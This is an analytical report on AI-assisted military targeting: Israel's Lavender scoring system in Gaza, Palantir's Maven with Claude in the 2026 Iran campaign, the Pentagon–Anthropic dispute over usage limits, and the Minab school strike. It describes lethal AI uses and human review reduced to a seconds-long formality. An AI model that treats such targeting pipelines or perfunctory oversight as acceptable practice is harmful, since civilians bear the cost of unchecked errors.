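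In practice the features often overlap. A militant's brother may share the militant's chat groups, address and sometimes phone, so kinship alone raises the brother's rating several times over. The features also change meaning in wartime. When ordinary people are fleeing their homes and borrowing phones, 40% of them may change phones too. Changing phones then no longer distinguishes militants from everyone else, but a model trained before the war would still multiply the odds that someone who did so is a militant by five.

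The missing list of harmless people creates another difficulty, because the model learns to predict who is already on the list of known militants. If that list is a fair sample of all militants, then for any given set of features:

chance of being on the list = chance of being a militant × share of militants already listed

If intelligence officers have listed a quarter of all militants, a model trained on that list will give someone with an 80% chance of being a militant a raw score of only 20%. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the score by a quarter, but the correction fails if the listed militants differ from the rest, as they probably did in Gaza. One senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The model therefore had to find junior members by their resemblance to people who had attracted more attention.

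Errors in the training list also affect the ratings of people who aren't on it. An officer who worked with the data science team said that the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". Suppose a list of 1,000 operatives contains 800 fighters and 200 civil defence workers, and that 10% of the fighters, 90% of the civil defence workers and 5% of the general population often call emergency dispatchers. If the list contained only fighters, making these calls often would double a person's estimated odds of being an operative. On the mixed list, 260 people often make them, so the habit multiplies the odds by 5.2. Ambulance drivers who were never on any list would move up the ranking.

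A later accuracy check might miss this if the checkers also count civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, because they would mark the model's identification of each worker as correct.

The cut-off then determines the length of the list. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose 20,000 people score above a high cut-off and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the cut-off adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, of whom perhaps only 60% are militants. The list now has 37,000 names, of which 8,800, or 24%, are wrong. The model has not changed, but a report of 90% accuracy still on file would describe only the shorter list.

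### What the officers described

Before the war, the IDF used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before putting someone in that category, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's role, find his house and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the officers said, the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

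About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were right. The military then approved general use of Lavender's lists. After that, the officers said, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a person. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women.

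At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 4,600 shifts at an hour per name. A larger staff could have spent an hour on each name, but one officer said that a junior militant was not worth the time.

Checking the target's sex would have caught some errors, such as when a militant had given his phone to his wife. It could not catch cases where he had given it to his son or brother, which B. called a common mistake. Reviewers would have approved wrongly listed men at about the same rate as real militants, so by the test in the first section, the review did not reduce that kind of error.

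The 10% error rate does not establish that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list at its peak, because the officers did not say whether the cut-off was the same when staff took the sample. Sample size is a smaller problem, since even 300 names would put the true accuracy rate for the sampled list roughly between 87% and 93%. It is also unclear what counted as accurate. +972 describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas" in one place, but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many people had some affiliation with it without being fighters.

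The officers told +972 that the military treated Lavender's outputs "as if it were a human decision". If their testimony is true, this fairly describes how the military decided who counted as a militant, but not the whole attack. B. said permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of harm to civilians, and people also chose the weapon and decided whom to track. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

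Automation bias explains only part of this. Some of the officers trusted the software, and B. preferred it to "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But they also say their command had dropped the requirement to check, so even a sceptical officer had little reason to open the file.

The officers witnessed events that outsiders could not see, though each saw only part of them. Some of their claims are better supported than others.

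| Claim | Officers who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four | The IDF denies that such a kill list existed |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on a target | One | No published record |
| Training data included civil defence workers | One | No published record |
| The military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two, with different figures | Soldiers' testimonies to an Israeli rights group, and reporting by the *New York Times* |
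| Junior militants were hit only with unguided bombs | Three | A US intelligence estimate that about 45% of Israel's air-dropped munitions were unguided, which fits the claim but does not prove it |

The officers also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. If the bombing stopped that early, it ended just as the military approved general use of the lists, and far fewer people died because of Lavender than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

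### The military's reply

The IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has compared it to a glorified Excel sheet. In an account first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF says that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. It says an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military gain and the expected harm to civilians. It also says that the tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate they are.

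Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did, so both could be true if commanders ignored or waived the rules in late 2023. But the IDF also makes a claim about practice, that analysts always make the identification, and the officers' account of the 20-second check contradicts it.

The IDF's case is weakest on what the software computes. Replying to the *Guardian*, which had reported the same testimony, the IDF denied using AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet a year earlier, in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University, its data science chief had described a tool that did this by ranking results and applying a threshold. That tool may not have been Lavender, but the denial covered all such systems, so it could be true only if the IDF had stopped using the tool. The data science chief also stressed that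 people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions, which supports the IDF's position on who approves attacks.

A database can hold a score for each person, so calling Lavender a database does not settle whether it scores people. An inspector would need to see whether it produces such a score and whether officers set a cut-off, but none of the relevant records is public. Access logs would show how long analysts kept each file open and whether they looked at the underlying intelligence. The original sample would show how the checkers had defined a militant, and a record of the cut-offs would show when the list grew. The names that analysts rejected would be most useful, because the IDF's claim of independent review would be sound if analysts had rejected many wrong names and few right ones.

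RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Correction would have been hard in any case, because a bombed house provides little evidence about whether the man inside was a fighter. Errors come to light more easily when the person survives and can deny the accusation. An article from West Point's Lieber Institute cites whistleblowers who said that a separate Israeli system, used for facial recognition at checkpoints, had flagged civilians as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests.

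### Testimony and denials since 2025

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated individual strikes and quoted David Kovar, a cyber and AI specialist with US Defense Department contracts, as saying that the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. His claim is stronger than that of the six officers, who described people in the loop doing very little. Kovar is an outside expert, so his statement is weaker evidence than theirs of what happened in the targeting rooms.

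The *Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence had identified bombing targets using phone calls collected through mass surveillance. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew cloud services from Unit 8200 after an inquiry. In 2026, *Haaretz* reported from internal documents that Israeli drones carried software to detect and classify targets while the drones were in flight. Neither report shows how carefully analysts checked Lavender's ratings.

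The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Its title is the military's Hebrew shorthand for expected civilian casualties. *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (Bahr, 2026) reports that 24 military insiders, their faces and voices disguised, say in the film that the military used AI to identify potential Hamas targets and bombed those people's homes, often knowing that families were inside. According to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), the film depicts mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions.

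The film's 24 witnesses are stronger evidence than the original six, and one of its directors said that they include people who designed the systems. But the other director is Abraham, and the film builds on his earlier reporting. The witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the original six are among them. The film therefore adds detail and numbers but is not fully independent confirmation.

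The Israeli army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). Ben Kimon (2026), in a Hebrew article for Ynet on the technology behind the *NAZA* dispute, reports that the army firmly denies approving strikes expected to kill hundreds of people. One of +972's sources had said that the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill a Hamas brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, in October 2023. A written estimate, if one survives, could settle this, but even an exact count of the dead could not, because the dispute is over how many deaths officers expected when they approved the strike.

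### What the software did and what people chose

A more accurate Lavender would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths in the kind of strike the officers describe. One of them gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 such houses from a list that is 10% wrong, and everyone inside dies. The strikes kill 900 militants, 100 wrongly listed men and 10,000 other civilians. With a perfect list, the air force bombs 100 fewer houses and kills 1,100 fewer civilians, but 9,000 still die. If it instead attacks the 1,000 men on the original list when each is alone, the only civilians killed are the 100 wrongly listed men.

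The officers said the military chose to strike people at home because its surveillance could find them most easily there. They partly agreed with the IDF's complaint that Hamas operates among civilians and puts tunnels under hospitals and schools. But they distinguished this from bombing family homes where no military activity was taking place.

Commanders also set how many civilians a strike could kill. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told reporters that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to the NZ Herald. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, says it rose to about 15 for a low-level militant in this war. In the American campaign against the Islamic State, a general had to seek special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The IDF denies using fixed allowances and says it assesses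 each strike individually.

B. said that after the first week this limit fell from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The limit later went up again. He mentioned no change in the software over that period.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the legality of Lavender, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak treat civilian harm as part of the system. This is partly right, because people can build a policy into software when they define a militant or decide that a tracker should watch for homes. A limit on civilian deaths also depends on the software that estimates how many people are in a house. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the IDF had posted online by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. If such an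 estimate missed half the residents, a limit of 20 deaths would in practice allow 40. But people chose each of these settings and could have changed them.

The software probably had its largest effect on the number of targets available. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the AI-assisted targeting division produced 100 a day in the 2021 fighting. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties. The system could reduce civilian casualties per strike and still increase the total if faster targeting leads to many more strikes.

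Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. He cites the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*'s account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that it bring down buildings.

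The exchange is good evidence of political pressure, if the newspaper's account is accurate. It is weaker evidence that the bombing depended on AI, since a leader who does not care about targets may order bombing without them. The military carried out its first 1,500 strikes at about 750 a day, well before it reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use. Those lists therefore cannot explain the opening pace, although targets from the Gospel and targets stored before the war may have helped. By 10 November the military had attacked 15,000 targets, an average of about 430 a day. Lavender's lists could have kept the bombing going once the other targets ran out.

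## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that military staffs used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The software reportedly used in Gaza proposed people and buildings to attack, whereas Maven also proposed how to attack its targets, and commanders relied on it for a whole campaign.

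Vision of Humanity reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. The White House gave the same total for the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to think-tank figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026), the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. These figures count the targets attacked, and the number the software proposed may be very different.

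### From data feed to strike order

Before Maven, an analyst trying to confirm the position of a missile launcher might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staffs used eight or nine systems between identifying a target and attacking it. Maven puts this work on one screen. The table shows how the labour is divided and is based mainly on Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir documents described by CSIS.

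| Step | Machine learning | Ordinary software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the data | Little needed | Puts feeds and databases on one map | Choose the sources and keep records current |
| Find candidates | Image models draw a yellow box round each object | Shows other data about the same place | Check the labels |
| List and rank | A language model can help compile and order the list | Filters and sorts entries | Set the priorities |
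| Match a weapon | Unclear from public accounts | Compares time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose among the options |
| Approve | None | Displays the package | Accept or refuse |
| Send the order | None needed | Passes target data to the unit | Carry out the attack |
| Assess | Models can help review images and reports | Shows new footage of the target | Judge whether to strike again |

Much of the system's value comes from combining data, though this is mostly routine engineering. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, many of them in incompatible formats.

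The weapon-matching step ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the attack, and the order depends on which criteria the software uses. Suppose a jet with a large bomb is 10 minutes from the launcher and a drone with a small missile is 25 minutes away. The software would rank the jet first by arrival time but the drone first by expected harm to people near the launcher. The criteria that CSIS mentions all concern the attacker's own forces, so an officer may have to raise the risk to those people separately.

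In the demonstrations, one user can select a target, choose a unit and order the strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, for artillery, the software sends the fire order automatically once a person has approved it. Air strikes take longer because aircraft need crews, escorts and refuelling, so choosing a target faster does not necessarily get an aircraft to it sooner. American doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's flights, though a few aircraft stay on alert for urgent targets. As of July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco knew of no AI system that managed the whole air-planning process, although classification limited what they could learn.

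### What Claude added

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic, trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to requests. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would bring it to classified networks. In a common design for such tools, an officer types a question, ordinary software retrieves the relevant records, and the model receives both and writes an answer. The officer could ask which air defence sites near a port had moved since yesterday, without knowing which database to search.

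Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models could process thousands of image detections and find patterns in them over time. He said they could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Klare describes a role closer to target selection, in which commanders could use Maven with Claude to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, rank them by strategic importance, and produce a new list after damage reports came in.

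A language model's ranking is harder to check than one based on fixed values, which an officer can recalculate. The model can generate reasons for its ranking, but they may not reflect how it produced the ranking, and rewording the request may change the result.

Press accounts disagree about how much Claude did on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Hvylya, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven, "powered by" Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described a smaller role, telling *Scientific American* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own.

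These accounts can mostly be reconciled, because a system can suggest a target that its language model did not find. Image models detect objects, and intelligence databases hold sites that analysts recorded years ago. If Claude retrieved and ranked those entries, a reporter could fairly say that Maven and Claude suggested the targets on the list, even though Claude had created none of the entries. Kahn also said that Claude had no connection to weapons. Without one, it could not fire a weapon, but it could still have proposed a target.

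The figure of 1,000 suggestions is also doubtful because it matches the number of targets that US forces struck. The two numbers would match only by coincidence or if commanders had accepted every suggestion and added no targets of their own. The Decoder probably reported a count of strikes as a count of suggestions. Planners had probably also listed many of the first day's targets before the war. The system's logs could show what Claude contributed, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor.

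### The dispute over permitted uses

When the campaign began, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, whose terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to permit the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the first strikes. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

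The Pentagon argued that a vendor must not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses of a critical tool. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Neither exception would have barred what Claude reportedly did in Iran, provided that a person did approve each attack. The dispute was over whether a supplier could keep limits in its contract that the law did not require.

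Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

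American forces were still using Anthropic's products in Iran operations in mid-March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact. Both men had an interest in saying the change went well, but if they are right, Maven's workflow does not depend on any particular language model.

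### Twenty people for the work of 2,000

The best-known evidence of Maven's speed comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that first tried the system in August 2020, with little success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. CSIS links the result to the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. It quotes an assessment that the corps matched the cell that handled urgent targets in 2003, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

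Some of this hundredfold reduction in staff is probably real, but the comparison is rough. The assessment counts about 20 people in the corps's own cell, but the 2003 figure is more than 2,000 staff from whom the cell "benefitted", which may be a wider group. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war rather than taking part in an exercise. Neither account gives an error rate for either team, so the smaller team may have chosen better or worse targets even if it was just as fast.

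On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could turn processes that once took hours and sometimes days into seconds. Both statements can be true, because software can shorten the preparation and leave the approval to a person, but they do not show how long that person spends on the approval.

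CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the existing air-planning process routinely handles hundreds of targets per cycle. Maven may well have helped staffs plan more strikes, but the increase was probably smaller than tenfold. Some of it must have come from the aircraft, missiles and prepared plans available at the start of the war.

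### Where the saved time went

Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that staffs used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose each target took 100 minutes of work, including three minutes of checking, and software then eliminated the other 97. The table shows several ways a staff could use the time saved, assuming that 5% of proposed targets are wrong and that longer checks catch more of the errors. The numbers are invented, except for Cukor's percentages.

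| Use of the saving | Staff-hours | Targets considered | Checking per target | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,000 | 600 | 3 minutes | 50% | 15 |
| More checking | 1,000 | 600 | 100 minutes | 90% | 3 |
| Fewer staff | 30 | 600 | 3 minutes | 50% | 15 |
| More checking and more targets | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 minutes | 80% | 30 |
| More targets | 1,000 | 20,000 | 3 minutes | 50% | 500 |

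When the staff uses part of the saving for checking and the rest to process more targets, reviewers spend almost seven times as long on each target. A smaller share of the approved targets are then wrong, but the number of wrong targets approved still doubles.

The Airborne Corps used the efficiency gain to work with fewer people. Public evidence suggests that in Iran, much of it was used to pursue more targets. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley presented the 13,000 targets in 38 days as "using AI at scale". Klare reports that military officials valued being able to select and reselect targets quickly because this kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

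There is less evidence of extra checking. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, The Decoder reports that the mechanisms for overseeing human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Faster software would not by itself provide more people able to question its output. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

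Staffs may still have used some of the time to check targets. Once the supply of weapons limits the number of strikes, staffs can spend longer checking each target without slowing the campaign. Stanley himself doubted that American supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months.

To find out whether they did, an investigator would need the number of reviewers, the time they spent and the number of targets they rejected. The number of reviewers is not public, but twenty working eight-hour shifts would have had about 28 minutes for each target at the campaign's average pace, and less than 10 on the first day unless they had done the work in advance.

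### The case for a shared picture

Supporters also expect Maven to prevent mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs who build target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. They warn that confusion between versions can lead to civilian casualties or attacks on friendly troops. A single live record would remove much of that danger. CSIS says that Maven also shows civilian populations and friendly forces in the same interface as the targets. The older methods were not safe either. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

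This is a good argument that Maven could reduce coordination errors. CSIS also says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. The White House said every target in Iran was a legitimate military target. The *New York Times* and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and a strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab.

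Critics worry most about the approval step. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply relied on the machine. Cooper's assurance does not resolve this concern, although Amaral's warning is not evidence of what officers did in Iran.

The shared picture also creates a risk that every office will repeat the same outdated entry. If the offices kept separate records, a mismatch might prompt someone to ask why. A correction would reach every office just as quickly, but only if someone entered it in a system connected to Maven.

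### Adoption since the campaign

The war sped up Maven's spread. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026, and the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

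In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network in the 2027 financial year.

Its officials now want to apply the same methods to supplies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven use the list of planned targets to keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to approve. If that works, shortages will slow attacks less often, and commanders in a hurry will have more reason to shorten the checks on each target.

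## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while pupils were in class. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The American target database still listed the building as a military site.

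Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry have told several news organisations that this outdated record led to the strike. Their accounts differ on why officers acted on it and whether the Maven Smart System made the mistake more likely.

### From naval compound to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the naval base share one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNN. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, dates the new wall to the same period. The base remained in use less than 100 yards from the school.

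Other signs of civilian use appeared over the years. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists a playground and sports markings. KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that a watchtower disappeared and the walls were painted in blues and pinks bright enough to see from space. Anyone could also have found the school online, because maps labelled it and it had its own website.

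The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

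The military's priorities help to explain the neglect. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB, had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. President Trump then made the Iranian navy one of the main targets of the war, so planners needed a part of the database that analysts had had little reason to maintain.

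### How the site reached the first day's list

A camera sighting probably did not make the school a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report that draws on interviews with former military leaders, describes how fixed sites usually become targets. Central Command has a target list that goes back decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

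Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. Analysts could not update all the old information in time.

The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and senior officials received messages that the material behind the list "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, which draws on CNN. Cohen writes in a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

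Bloomberg's investigation found that military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, however, the *Washington Post* reported that the target list described the building as a factory, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

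Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). No public document names the person who then approved the attack or shows what was on the screen at the time.

### The strike and the dead

The governor of Hormozgan province said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m. Just Security estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It reports that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two cruise missile hits on the school, while Newswav describes six hits on the military compound and a seventh on the school. These counts may cover different areas. The weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States used in this war.

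The UN mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. In the passages Anzalone quotes, the mission accuses officers of aiming at the building without properly checking what it was. It called this failure "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. Anzalone himself writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, which could suggest that officers knew what it was, but the mission does not make that charge in the passages he quotes.

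In September the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes the mission's statement, which names the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes a legally distinct offence, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot bring cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

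Published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Iranian state media, in one version | 168 | "most" | Naharnet |
| Iranian state media, in another version | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian authorities in March | at least 175 | not given | Human Rights Watch |

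The two versions from state media may differ because of a misunderstanding. In March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of a reported 168 dead, including teachers and school staff (the recording is in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026)). If 168 was the total, a report that took it as the number of children and added 14 teachers would have counted the teachers twice.

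The mission's figure of 157 is the most credible, partly because it came after months of investigation. It is also only one more than the prosecutor's 156, although the two may share some records. Shalev lists the prosecutor's categories as 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which add up to only 155.

### The unpublished inquiry

The American military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told the Associated Press for an investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and what it did. The results indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

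Trump at first publicly blamed Iran. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. This is the closest a senior commander has come to accepting responsibility.

A general from outside Central Command led a fuller investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators, even though other commanders could have used it to avoid similar mistakes while the strikes went on. They also said nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence.

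A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. One of CNN's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time. The official's explanation could plausibly account for a delay of a few weeks in the spring, but it does not explain why Congress had still seen nothing in July, when Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported new demands for the findings.

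On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to name a release date for the report by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the latest date for which the report's status is known, the Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date.

So most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Readers cannot tell which offices these officials work in, and blame could fall on the DIA for the database, Central Command for the approval, or the Pentagon's leadership for the staff cuts.

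### Four accounts of the cause

Albergotti's sources told him in March that people were to blame, not AI. They said officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software could have compared the images or searched the internet.

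Later reporting has weakened part of this account. The analyst's 2019 note shows that someone in American intelligence recognised the changes, so the larger failure was that the information never reached the target database. The argument that AI would have caught the mistake also needs qualifying, because the military already had software that could compare images, and such software finds changes only if someone runs it on the right pair.

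CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders, who they say overrode correct warnings from the software. This is the reverse of the usual worry about automation, that people will follow software when it is wrong. The warnings seem to have been general, though. If they covered much of the Iranian list, they would not have singled out the school, and acting on them would have meant rechecking many sites just before the war. That makes the decision easier to understand, but it also means commanders knew the problem was widespread.

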